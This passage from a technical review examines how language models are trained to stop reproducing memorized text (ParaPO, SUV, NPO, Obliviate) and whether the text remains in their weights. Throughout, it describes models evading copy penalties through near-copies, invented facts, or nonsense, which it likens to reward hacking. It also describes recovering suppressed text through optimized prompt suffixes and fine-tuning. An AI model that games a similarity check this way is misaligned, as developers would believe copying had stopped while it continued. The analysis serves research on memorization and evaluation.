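- For an Ohio court order, it wrote new terms for the same kind of stay, partly from phrases in the prompt, and scored 88.
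- For another licence, it stopped after a few characters and scored 99.95, the highest of the four. BLEU's length penalty makes such fragments look very dissimilar.

The way Kassem discounted the reward may explain why the first two begin as copies. The discount was 5% for each token between a choice and the end of the output, so the first of 50 tokens received only about 8% of the reward. Training therefore rewarded changes to later tokens much more strongly.

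Whether such changes help depends on what the passage contains. If a model replaces Alice's address with an invented one, that output no longer reveals where she lives. Kassem calls this paraphrasing, but it replaces the fact. Rewording a paragraph of an article can preserve its facts and the order of its points. The SacreBLEU score alone doesn't distinguish replaced facts from reworded text.

### Where the lost probability goes

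Probabilities sum to 1, so other outputs gain whatever an exact copy loses. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) shows that, for a single token, training the memorized token's probability to zero has the same effect as blocking it with a filter, as long as the ratios among the other tokens stay unchanged. The runner-up, often a synonym, gains the most. If the memorized token "basement" had a probability of 0.90 and "cellar" had 0.06, removing "basement" raises "cellar" to 0.60. Actual gradient steps raise the runner-up slightly more than this. A small step that lowers the memorized token's log-probability raises every other token's raw score in proportion to its current probability, so the runner-up also gains relative to the other alternatives.

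Reinforcement learning reaches near-copies by a less direct route, by reinforcing the ones that the model already writes among its exact copies.

The KL penalty pushes in the same direction. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, give the distribution that maximizes reward minus KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward. In the archive example, suppose the original model writes the exact copy 90% of the time, the paraphrase 9.8%, and the copy in capitals and the unrelated text 0.1% each. Suppose also that the reward runs from 0 to 1 and ignores case, and that β is 0.2. The paraphrase's factor is then $e^3$, or about 20, and the unrelated text's is $e^5$, or about 148. After rescaling, the paraphrase has 65% of the probability, the exact copy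 30% and the unrelated text 5%. The paraphrase ends up more likely than the unrelated text, despite its lower reward, because it started out 98 times as likely.

These numbers depend heavily on the scale of the reward. Kassem defines negative SacreBLEU on a scale from 0 to 100 but doesn't say whether training rescaled it. Without rescaling, a β of 0.2 has almost no effect, and at the optimum the model puts nearly all of its probability on unrelated or meaningless text. Near-copies would then be a temporary stage in training, which fits the question marks that appeared later. The scale could also explain why negative BERTScore, which has a much smaller range, changed the outputs less.

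In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured where the probability removed from a target answer goes. They studied unlearning rather than PPO, and their penalty applied directly to the target answer's probability. They took a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned facts about invented authors, sampled its answers before unlearning and sorted them by probability. A second model rated the most probable answers as closest in meaning to the targets.

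Li and colleagues then followed these groups during training. Gradient ascent, which lowers the target's probability, at first made the other likely answers more probable. Later it made them less probable too, and in one example the model only repeated the word "always". Negative preference optimization (NPO), whose updates shrink once the target has become improbable, kept the likely answers probable throughout. When asked which language an author writes in, the NPO model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The original answer said the same in a longer sentence, but ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

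The answer "English" is easy to guess, so it is weak evidence on its own. Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing the NPO model with one retrained without the target data. The NPO model's answers were considerably closer in meaning to the originals than the retrained model's were. Together with the low ROUGE-L scores, this is good evidence of evasion, whereas Kassem's experiment shows only a low score on wording. When Li and colleagues extended the penalty to the model's own most confident answers, both those answers and the target became less probable.

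*ReLearn* (2025) compares models that have several plausible next tokens with models that have only one. When there are several, suppressing the top token promotes the second, and further suppression spreads the probability over random tokens. When there is only one, the probability goes to random tokens straight away. A thoroughly memorized passage resembles the second case because each next token is close to certain, so penalizing the passage's probability directly may produce broken text more often than near-copies.

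### Other training runs that penalize copying

Few researchers have repeated Kassem's design, but several have since included copying or novelty in a reward. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) used the penalty that is easiest to evade. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to simplify sentences and subtracted half of the maximum reward when the output was identical to the input. Changing one word avoids the penalty. The reference simplifications often change only a few words, so a near-copy could also score well on the rest of the reward. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues don't report how often near-copies appeared.

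*RLCP* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar scheme to SDXL, a text-to-image model. The reward grew with the generated image's distance from a protected image on two measures, one of what the image depicts and one of how it looks to a viewer. The objective again included a KL penalty. On cartoon characters, a combined similarity score fell from 70% to 21%. With only one measure in the reward, it fell to 38% or 30%, depending on the measure, so training against one measure leaves similarity that the other can detect. FID, a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better, also worsened from 15.1 to 20.8.

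Rewarding novelty has the same weakness as rewarding dissimilarity, because nonsense is novel too. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues had expert writers annotate human and AI text. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative. In text from open models, more novel expressions also tended to fit their context less well. *ExTra* (2026) avoids rewarding nonsense by counting novelty only when an answer is correct. It measures novelty against the model's own earlier answers, not against training text, but the same condition could have kept Kassem's models from being rewarded for adding question marks. However, the condition requires a task whose answers a program can check, which rules out continuing a news article.

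*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) instead rewards a model for matching the true continuation, to find out whether the model was trained on the text. One version of the reward counts each n-gram only once, so the model can't score by repeating itself. The same method could test how quickly a model like Kassem's starts copying again, but it would need a comparison model to measure how much the reward itself teaches.

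Pham and colleagues provide the best evidence that evasion isn't inevitable. Their models answered questions from passages in the prompt, so they were copying from the prompt, not from memory. The basic reward was the share of sentences that a checker found supported by the passages. Qwen3.5-9B learned to copy when trained with GRPO on this reward alone. On one set of questions, the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14.

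Pham and colleagues then penalized words in verbatim runs of five or more. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, up from 6.1%. Two Llama models under the same kind of penalty cut their copying by more than half, mostly by rewording, while their refusals rose by only two or three percentage points on average.

Pham and colleagues' own method scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets no reward if at least half of its words are in copied runs, if it says no more than the question did, or if the passages don't support it. This reduced copying without the refusals. The copy test compares only words, so the models could have passed it with close paraphrases. The check for support also favored close paraphrases, because it was more likely to accept sentences that stayed close to the passages. Pham and colleagues looked for this, but close paraphrases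 became rarer in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The share of the models' own sentences that were just below the copying threshold also fell during training, from 11.3% to 9.2%.

These models could earn the full reward by writing their own supported sentences, and they already wrote many of those before training. Kassem's models, by contrast, started from passages for which the memorized continuation was by far the most probable, and their reward gave no credit for replacing it with something true or useful.

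## What changes when a model is trained to prefer paraphrases of memorized text?

Kassem's method rewarded a model for departing from a memorized passage but did not provide alternative text. Paraphrase Preference Optimization, or ParaPO (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025), provides it in the form of paraphrases. The researchers collected about 16,000 segments of web text that a model had memorized and had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, rewrite each one. They then trained the memorizing model to prefer the rewritten version.

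The larger model had instructions to keep the meaning and approximate length but change the words. One segment is a job ad for a medical centre in Nashville, whose employees "come to work each day with the simple aim of changing the world". In the paraphrase, they are "united by a shared goal of making a profound impact". A model that learned exactly what such pairs show would keep producing the content of memorized passages in new words. That would be evasion, even though no detector scores the model's outputs during this training.

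### The loss, and what it leaves open

ParaPO uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of texts and needs no reward model. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

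Here *x* is the context, $y_w$ is the preferred text (in ParaPO, the paraphrase), and $y_l$ is the rejected text (the memorized original). $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model from before training. Each ratio measures how far training has moved a text's probability from its starting value. The logistic function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much a given change counts.

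Before the first update, both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training then makes the paraphrase ten times as probable and the original one-tenth as probable, the two logarithms differ by ln 100, or about 4.6, and the loss falls to 0.49.

The loss would also be 0.49 if the paraphrase's probability stayed the same and the original became a hundred times less probable, or if the paraphrase became ten times less probable and the original a thousand times less. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They note that methods of this kind often lower the absolute probability of the example texts, and that the resulting models drift toward unintended outputs, much as in reward hacking. So ParaPO's pairs may not teach paraphrasing at all, because the loss only requires the original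 to become less probable relative to the paraphrase.

(Chen and colleagues also ran ordinary fine-tuning on the paraphrases as a baseline. That procedure has the opposite gap: it raises the paraphrase's probability but contains no term for the original.)

The loss also depends only on the probability of a whole segment, which is the product of its token probabilities. A hundredfold drop for a 50-token segment could mean that every token became about 9% less probable, or that a single token went from 0.9 to 0.009 and the other 49 stayed the same.

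### Less copying, and far fewer quotations

The model was trained for only about 500 updates, which is two passes over 16,000 pairs in batches of 64. The table shows the scores of Llama 3.1 8B before and after training.

| Test | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing web snippets | 33.4 | 21.6 | −35% |
| Continuing books | 15.6 | 1.6 | −90% |
| Creative writing | 17.3 | 12.9 | −25% |
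| Recalling famous quotations | 26.5 | 1.5 | −94% |

In the first two tests, the model continues a real text, and ROUGE-L measures how closely its output matches the true continuation. In the third, it writes stories, poems and speeches, and the score measures their overlap with the Pile in runs of 11 words. A high score is bad in the first three rows but good in the last, because someone who asks for a famous line usually wants the exact words.

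All the training segments came from the web, yet copying from books fell much more than copying from web pages, and recall of quotations fell most. If the model had forgotten individual passages, copying from web pages should have fallen most. A general tendency to avoid reciting memorized text explains the pattern better, as it did for Kassem's test passages. But the tests are not equally hard, because the web snippets come from a benchmark of easily extracted text, which the model may have memorized more strongly.

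Chen and colleagues also built pairs from random web segments to test whether memorized text was necessary. Using memorized text made an important difference to how far copying fell, which suggests that the effect is not just a by-product of DPO or of training on a larger model's prose. A random segment already has a low probability, so lowering it further does little to train the model to depart from a passage it could recite. Unlearning methods, by comparison, hardly affected creative writing, where the score fell only to 16.9.

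### Long matches fell and short ones did not

The creative-writing results come with a second measure, the Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, introduced to estimate how much of a text someone could assemble from phrases already on the web. It rests on *L*-uniqueness, the share of words in a text *x* that lie in no run of *L* or more words occurring in a reference corpus. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), which still relies on the index, aggregates it over a range of lengths from *a* to *b*:

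$$\text{CI}(x) = \sum_{L=a}^{b} \text{uniq}(x, L)$$

A higher index means less overlap. Chen and colleagues report values that are all between 0 and 1, so they presumably averaged over the lengths instead of summing. Besides Llama, they tested Tulu 3 8B, an open instruction-following model built on Llama 3.1, and Tulu 3 8B SFT, an earlier version that had not gone through preference training.

| Model and genre | 5-word overlap (%) | 11-word overlap (%) | Creativity Index |
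|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, stories | 99.0 → 98.4 | 17.3 → 14.0 | 0.378 → 0.408 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, poems | 96.5 → 97.1 | 12.4 → 11.9 | 0.472 → 0.468 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, stories | 98.5 → 98.2 | 19.8 → 7.3 | 0.352 → 0.462 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, speeches | 98.2 → 98.5 | 23.3 → 10.8 | 0.349 → 0.428 |
| Tulu 3 8B, stories | 97.4 → 97.0 | 7.5 → 3.8 | 0.488 → 0.536 |

Most of Llama's improvement came from speeches, which are not in the table. There the 11-word overlap fell from 22.3% to 13.7%. (The three genres average 13.2% after training, slightly more than the 12.9 given for creative writing as a whole.)

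Chen and colleagues speculate, from the contrast between long and short runs, that the model learns to depart from a memorized text after reproducing a long stretch of it. If so, the passage is still in the weights and ParaPO suppresses it. The output might then resemble what MemFree forces a model to produce, which is a copied opening followed by different text.

Another possibility is that the short overlaps have nothing to do with copying, because most five-word runs in ordinary English have been used before. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) provides a human baseline, using Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date. For each token, it measures the longest run ending there that also occurs in the Pile. The average was 4.74 tokens, and 98% of ten-token runs were new. Tokens are often shorter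 than words, so these figures can't be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' percentages, but they show the same steep drop in overlap from short runs to long ones in human-written text.

The counting method raises the short-run figure further. If overlap is the complement of *L*-uniqueness, a word counts as overlapping if any of the five five-word runs that contain it occurs in the corpus. If each run had an independent 57% chance of matching, the chance that all five fail would be 0.43⁵, or about 1.5%, so 98.5% of the words would count as overlapping. Real matches cluster, so the true share of matching runs is probably higher than 57%. The score was close to its maximum before training began and could hardly fall unless the model started to write strange English, so the innocent reading is enough to explain why it didn't fall.

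If the index averages overlap over lengths from 5 to 11 words, its rise of 0.11 for the SFT model's stories means that overlap fell by 11 points on average. It fell by 12.5 points at 11 words and 0.3 points at five, so the average fall at lengths from six to ten was about 13 points. A model that broke up its copying by changing one word in every ten would lose its 11-word matches but keep its six- to nine-word matches. So the SFT model was probably not producing the light near-copies that slip past a 10-gram filter, but either leaving the passages for ordinary prose or rewording them heavily. The calculation doesn't show how far into a passage the model departed from it, so it can't confirm Chen and colleagues' guess about timing.

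Heavy rewording of memorized text would still be evasion, but a count of exact matches can't detect it. Lu and colleagues built a search that also finds close paraphrases, using Word Mover's Distance, which adds up how far the word embeddings of one phrase must move to become those of another. On novel writing, human authors' 11-word uniqueness exceeded that of OLMo Instruct, an open model, by 3.7 percentage points when the search counted only exact matches and by 16.3 points when it included close paraphrases. Much of the model's text was therefore new only in wording. Chen and colleagues counted exact matches, so a shift from exact copies to close paraphrases could account for the whole drop they measured. Running Lu and colleagues' search on text generated before and after ParaPO training would directly test for evasion.

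Ordinary post-training can also lower exact overlap. The finished Tulu 3 8B, trained without any paraphrase pairs, had an 11-word overlap of 7.5% in stories, almost the same as the SFT version after ParaPO. ParaPO did better on speeches, at 10.8% against 16.8%, and worse on poems. Lu and colleagues found the opposite effect in older models, whose creativity index, which falls as overlap rises, dropped by 30% on average after training on human preferences. A change in general style can evidently raise or lower exact overlap substantially, so a fall in overlap is only weak evidence that a model has learned something specific about memorized text.

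### The same loss with an invented continuation

The closest work to a replication is *SUV* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from about the same time. *SUV* also applied DPO to passages that Llama 3.1 8B had memorized, this time from 500 well-known books. The preferred text was a continuation that the model invented in a different genre, rather than a paraphrase. The method also added two constraints on the weight changes to protect the model's other abilities.

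| ROUGE-L above | Passages before | Passages after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5,133 | 1,176 |
| 0.3 | 2,762 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 1,264 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 751 | 6 |

Strong matches almost disappeared, while weak ones fell less. Average ROUGE-L over all the passages did not fall (11.5 before and 11.6 after). This resembles the ParaPO result, but here the training target was text with a different story, so covert paraphrase probably does not explain the remaining overlap. The result supports the view that some overlap with any text is normal. The removal was also incomplete, since at least one passage still scored 86 out of 100.

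Xu and colleagues give an example from the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book. The prompt stops just before the book describes the Dursleys as "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The trained model writes "perfectly normal, boring people", then mentions money they made from "the wizarding world". Its output departs from the source after two words, far sooner than Chen and colleagues' guess would suggest. The model still associates the passage with the book, since the prompt doesn't mention wizards.

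Training with DPO alone lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.654 to 0.549. Adding the two constraints kept it between 0.646 and 0.653, depending on how Xu and colleagues combined them.

### Which text became less likely

Chen and colleagues also measured how ParaPO changes the probability that a model assigns to text. They took a snippet from each of 10,000 web documents that they had not used in training and computed its negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more predictable text, before and after ParaPO. The values for most snippets barely changed, but many of the most predictable snippets became noticeably less likely. The researchers conclude that ParaPO lowers probability more for text that is likely memorized than for other text.

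None of these snippets was in the training pairs, so this is again a general effect and not the forgetting of particular passages. The effect may not be specific to memorized text, because text can be predictable without being memorized, like the stock-options notice written from a template. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compared a model's token probabilities with those of a reference model that had less exposure to the same text. This comparison identified the tokens that had gained from training on that text with an AUROC of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model's own confidence scored 0.48. Confidence over a whole snippet may be a better guide than confidence in one token, but ParaPO might also have made the model less sure of predictable text in general.

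Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top tenth of token positions held between 30% and 89% of the exposed model's advantage over the reference model. In a sentence that gives someone's phone number, for instance, the advantage lies mostly in the digits. A model can therefore make an exact recitation improbable by changing its predictions at a few distinctive positions, and this could be enough to satisfy the DPO loss. Some newer methods make such targeted changes deliberately. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that finds the neurons responsible at selected positions in a known continuation and edits their output.

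Training can lower the probability of memorized text without removing that text from the weights. El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, inserted a new layer between the body of Llama 3.1 8B and the final step that turns its internal state into token probabilities. They trained only the new layer, to pass on less detail. This substantially reduced the probability of exact continuations from four novels. The original weights did not change, so removing the layer would restore the old model, including the text it had memorized.

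El Zein and colleagues score the probability of the true continuation instead of checking a single output, which is the more informative test here. If ParaPO reduced a continuation's probability from 0.9 to 0.009, greedy decoding would very likely produce something else, but repeated sampling would still produce the exact text about once in 110 attempts.

### Copying that depends on the prompt

The strongest sign that ParaPO leaves memorized text in place comes from a variant that Chen and colleagues developed to preserve recall of famous quotations. They added system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede the user's request, to the training pairs. In the DPO loss, the system prompt is part of the context *x*, so the model can learn a different preference for each prompt. Half of the training data were general preference pairs unrelated to copying.

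With a prompt that permits copying, Tulu 3 8B scored 28.0 on recalling quotations before the training and 27.5 after it. The next table gives the results with a prompt that demands wholly original text.

| Test | Untreated, no such prompt | Untreated, with prompt | Trained, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web snippets | 19.9 | 16.1 | 7.6 |
| Books | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Creative writing | 8.7 | 8.4 | 6.3 |

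Without training, the instruction had little effect. After training, the same instruction cut web copying by more than half, and the model could still recite quotations when the prompt allowed it. A system prompt doesn't change any weights, so training must have left at least the quotations in them. When quotation recall fell from 26.5 to 1.5 in the earlier result, Llama had probably learned to stop quoting without losing the quotations.

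The inference is less direct for the web snippets because they are different texts from the quotations. A high web score under the permissive prompt would show that the model had retained the snippets too. A low score could mean that it had forgotten them, or only that its reluctance to reproduce memorized text had spread to both prompts.

Zhang and colleagues, whose experiment supplied the loss above, used DPO to make models quote *more*, which shows how easily preference training can adjust copying. They wanted answers that readers could check against Wikipedia. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama 2 7B Chat, ranked them by the share of 25-character runs that occur in Wikipedia, and trained the model to prefer the answers with more quotation. That share rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. On questions from a source not used in training, it rose from 26.8% to 41.4%. As in the Tulu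 experiment, an instruction alone did little, raising the share only from 34.9% to 36.2%.

The model wrote all the preferred answers itself, so the training supplied no Wikipedia passages that it wasn't already writing. Most of the additional quotations must therefore have come from pretraining. This means the DPO loss can make a model quote more without adding to what it has stored, and can presumably make it quote less without removing anything.

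ParaPO's results aren't explained by the model producing broken text. Training on paraphrase pairs alone weakened Tulu's ability to follow instructions, but the version with system prompts and general preference data scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, compared with 32.8 for Tulu without ParaPO.

The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues point out that larger models memorize more, which makes them harder to correct but more informative to test. A larger model is also likely to be better at paraphrasing, so it might learn to reword a passage from the same training pairs that only teach a small model to abandon it. Even at 8 billion parameters, ParaPO had little effect on non-literal copying. Tulu's stories reused somewhat fewer events from existing books but slightly more characters.

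## Is the memorized text still in the model after it stops appearing?

After training with the version of ParaPO that uses system prompts, the model still held the quotations it had memorized, since a different prompt brought them back. Most models have no such prompt, so to find out whether a model still holds a passage it no longer produces, researchers measure the passage's probability, sample many continuations, or train the model briefly on other text and check whether the passage returns.

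### How to look for text that a model no longer produces

A probability test doesn't depend on which token the sampler picks. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) divide songs and books into overlapping windows, each with a 100-character prefix and a 100-character continuation. They count a window as extractable if the model gives the whole continuation a probability of at least 0.001. If 100 characters contain about 25 tokens, the threshold requires an average probability of 76% per token, which is hard to reach by guessing. Falling below the threshold is weaker evidence that the text is gone, because a sharp drop in probability at a single token can cause it.

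Sampling also works when a model's probabilities aren't available. The chance of seeing a continuation of probability *p* at least once in *n* attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 100 attempts, *p* must be about 3% for a 95% chance of seeing the continuation, and one at the 0.001 threshold would appear less than 10% of the time.

Both tests depend on the prompt. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren et al., 2025) surveys work in which a model unlearned with gradient ascent could still answer correctly when the prompt contained only part of the original text. Prompts with optimized nonsense suffixes recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. A stronger attack feeds optimized embeddings directly into the model, but it can produce statements that the model never saw in training, so its successes are weak evidence that the model retained the text.

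Further training has a similar problem, because it could teach the model the missing text again. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, therefore keep that text out of the retraining data. If a passage too long to guess then reappears, the weights must have held it.

### Training on one author's novels brings back another's

Liu and colleagues applied this test to much larger models than those in the penalty experiments. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries of book excerpts into the excerpts, then gave the models summaries of books not used in this training. In the main version, all the training books were by Haruki Murakami, and the 51 test books were by 32 other authors.

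Their measure is book memorization coverage, or bmc@*k*. For each summary, the model writes 100 texts. A program finds every run of at least *k* consecutive words that one of these texts shares with any part of the book, and discards matches that the summary itself could have supplied. The score is the share of the book that the remaining runs cover:

$$\text{bmc@}k = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{words of the book covered by at least one run of } k \text{ or more words}}{\text{all words of the book}}$$

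With *k* set to 5, pairs of unrelated books scored 0.90 on average, and a book scored against text that the fine-tuned models had written for a different book got 11.10. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36, which is below 11.10, so it showed no sign of memorization on this measure. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.54.

The average hides large differences between books, as these results for GPT-4o show.

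| Book | bmc@5 before | bmc@5 after | Longest run before (words) | Longest run after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 8 | 92 | 11 | 394 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6 | 72 | 18 | 425 |
| *The Client* | 8 | 47 | 15 | 20 |
| *Human Acts* | 6 | 25 | 13 | 15 |

*The Client* scored 47 with no run longer than 20 words. Short runs are common in English, and a hundred attempts at the same detailed summary will match many of them by chance. The 11.10 figure probably understates this effect because it comes from texts about a different plot. Across the Murakami-trained models, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 6% were in runs of 50 or more.

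The long runs are much stronger evidence. Even if a model guessed each next word correctly half the time, it would produce a run of 400 words by luck only about once in 10<sup>120</sup> attempts. The text of *The Handmaid's Tale* isn't in Murakami's novels, and the prompts contained only summaries. The amount of wording a summary shared with its excerpt barely predicted how much the model reproduced. For GPT-4o, 40% of the runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one summarized.

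The choice of training text mattered a lot. For *The Handmaid's Tale*, training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as training on Murakami's, but machine-written stories in the same format raised the score only slightly and produced almost no long runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the extra training works by reconnecting a model with text from its pretraining, which almost certainly included Woolf. But the stories also differ from Woolf in style, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining exposure caused the difference. Recent novels that the models had never seen would be a better control. If the researchers had tried only the machine-written stories, the book would have seemed to be gone from the model.

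### What ordinary instruction tuning hides

Meta released both the base model of Llama 3.1 405B and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, so Liu and colleagues could test both on the same books. The base model reached a bmc@5 of 92.0, with runs of up to 2,680 words. The instruction-tuned model scored between 10.5 and 24.5. Fine-tuning that model on Murakami brought the scores back up to between 49.7 and 80.3. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although the fine-tuning text was in English.

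The recovery suggests that the instruction-tuned model was suppressing the text, because Murakami's novels could not have supplied the words of other authors' books. The model's outputs alone would have suggested that it had lost most of this text. A score of 49.7 would not be convincing by itself, given the result for *The Client*. The restored scores stayed below 92.0, so some text may have been lost, or the fine-tuning may have brought back only part of what remained.

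This evidence about training penalties is still indirect, because Meta is not known to have used a reproduction detector in Llama's instruction tuning, and AI companies don't disclose how they train their models against regurgitation. A direct test would be to take a model trained with a similarity penalty, like Kassem's, and fine-tune it on unrelated novels.

Instruction tuning can reduce copying without a penalty for copying. Chen and colleagues measured this on Llama 3.1 8B with the Tulu training data. The first stage, ordinary training on example answers, cut the book-copying score from 16.0 to 1.8, while recall of famous texts on request rose from 26.5 to 30.0. The two tests use different texts, but the contrast suggests that the model can still recite but learned when to do it.

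### Lowering the probability of chosen texts

Unlearning methods start from the texts that a developer wants the model to forget. Gradient ascent lowers their probability with nothing to stop it, while the steps of negative preference optimization (NPO) shrink along the way. NPO's loss is the half of the DPO loss that concerns the rejected text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

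Negative preference optimization takes the same steps as gradient ascent but multiplies each one by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where *r* is the text's current probability divided by its original probability. This factor starts at 1. With β at 0.1, it falls to about 0.4 once the text has become a million times less probable.

Chen and colleagues used gradient ascent and NPO as baselines for ParaPO, training Llama to forget the test books. Its book-copying score fell from 15.6 to 0.4 with gradient ascent and to 0.0 with NPO. Copying from web pages fell only from 33.4 to about 28, and creative writing hardly changed. This narrower effect looks more like removal than ParaPO's broad one does, but suppressing those particular books would give the same scores. Quotation recall also fell, from 26.5 to 17.0, so the effect was not limited to copying from the chosen books.

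Jha and colleagues found much more spillover. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to forget 50 songs and books each, then counted extractable windows in those works and in others they had not targeted. The table shows averages for three methods when the training used the targeted works' own text. SimNPO is a simplified NPO, UNDIAL trains a model toward its own predictions with the memorized tokens made less likely, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the targeted text.

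| Method | Fewer extractable windows, requested works | Fewer extractable windows, other works | Questions about the works (points) | General tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 100% | 85% | −9.6 | −5.1 |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 84% | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| RMU | 68% | 66% | −1.2 | −5.9 |

With UNDIAL, the models kept their general abilities and most of their knowledge of what happens in the songs and books, but they also lost the wording of works that weren't included in that training. Jha and colleagues suspect this happened because the works share supporting text in the training data. They found matches for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one corpus, and their examples of matching documents include a Python file and a sandwich review. But a general habit of not continuing memorized text would also explain this loss and would fit the results of Kassem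 and ParaPO. In that case, much of the text below the threshold is probably still in the weights.

After unlearning, a model can also still produce the content in different words. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), NPO reduced exact matches with a set of stories to zero, and BLEU and ROUGE-L fell to levels typical of substantial paraphrase. Similarity in style and content also fell, but did not disappear. The paper suggests that the models may not have forgotten the stories, and that NPO may only have changed how they tell them. That would be evasion, as in Li and colleagues' NPO experiment. But two stories in the same genre also resemble each other, so the remaining similarity needs to be compared with a baseline like the retrained model in that experiment.

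### Obliviate, which aims only at the wording

Some developers want the model to retain the content. In *Obliviate*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) try to stop a model from reproducing a text word for word while preserving its understanding of that text. They train on tokens at regular intervals along the passage. In their experiments, this is the token after every five. At each of these positions, they take the model's ten most probable tokens, remove the memorized one, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and train the model toward the resulting distribution. At all other positions, a second loss penalizes changes to the model's predictions.

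This builds the effect of a MemFree filter into the weights, and it suppresses the memorized text by design. If someone supplies the true text up to a given point, with the original words restored where the model would alter them, the model should still predict most of the words between those alterations as it did before.

Russinovich and Salem made four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters memorize ten synthetic articles of about 380 words each. The longest match between output and article was over 360 words before treatment and four or five words afterwards. For passages from well-known books that the models had memorized in pretraining, the longest match fell to between two and five words. Scores on four general benchmarks stayed within 1% of the originals.

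Russinovich and Salem call this measure the longest common subsequence, but it presumably counts unbroken runs of words, since two long English texts share more than five words in order by chance. If so, a low value doesn't rule out a near-copy. A 380-word article with every sixth word replaced shares no run longer than five words with the original, and its edit distance from the original is about 63. Russinovich and Salem report an edit distance of a little over 60, up from five or six. But the share of matching word pairs also fell sharply, and in one example in the paper the output turns into completely different content, which suggests that the models did stop reproducing the text. Russinovich and Salem design for ordinary use and accept that a determined attacker might still get the text out, so either result might be acceptable to a developer with the same aim.

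### Does unlearned text come back?

Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to memorize an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then used gradient ascent, among other methods, to make it unlearn the excerpt. Next, they trained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which another model had written and which contained nothing from the excerpt. Given the first half of an 80-word chunk of the excerpt, the retrained model came much closer to the original second half than the unlearned model did, and in some cases reproduced it verbatim. The test used only 15 chunks. The model had also memorized the excerpt shortly before unlearning it, so text memorized in pretraining might behave differently.

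A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests how text can return. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred repeatedly, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often the retrained model wrote the pair, grouped by how many times the pair had occurred in the original training.

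| Retraining steps | Once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Retraining restored the link between "Anthony" and "Mark", even though the retraining data never contained "Mark" after "Anthony". Unlearning had made both names unlikely without breaking the association between them. If whole passages behave the same way, those a model has seen many times, and so memorized best, should be the easiest to bring back.

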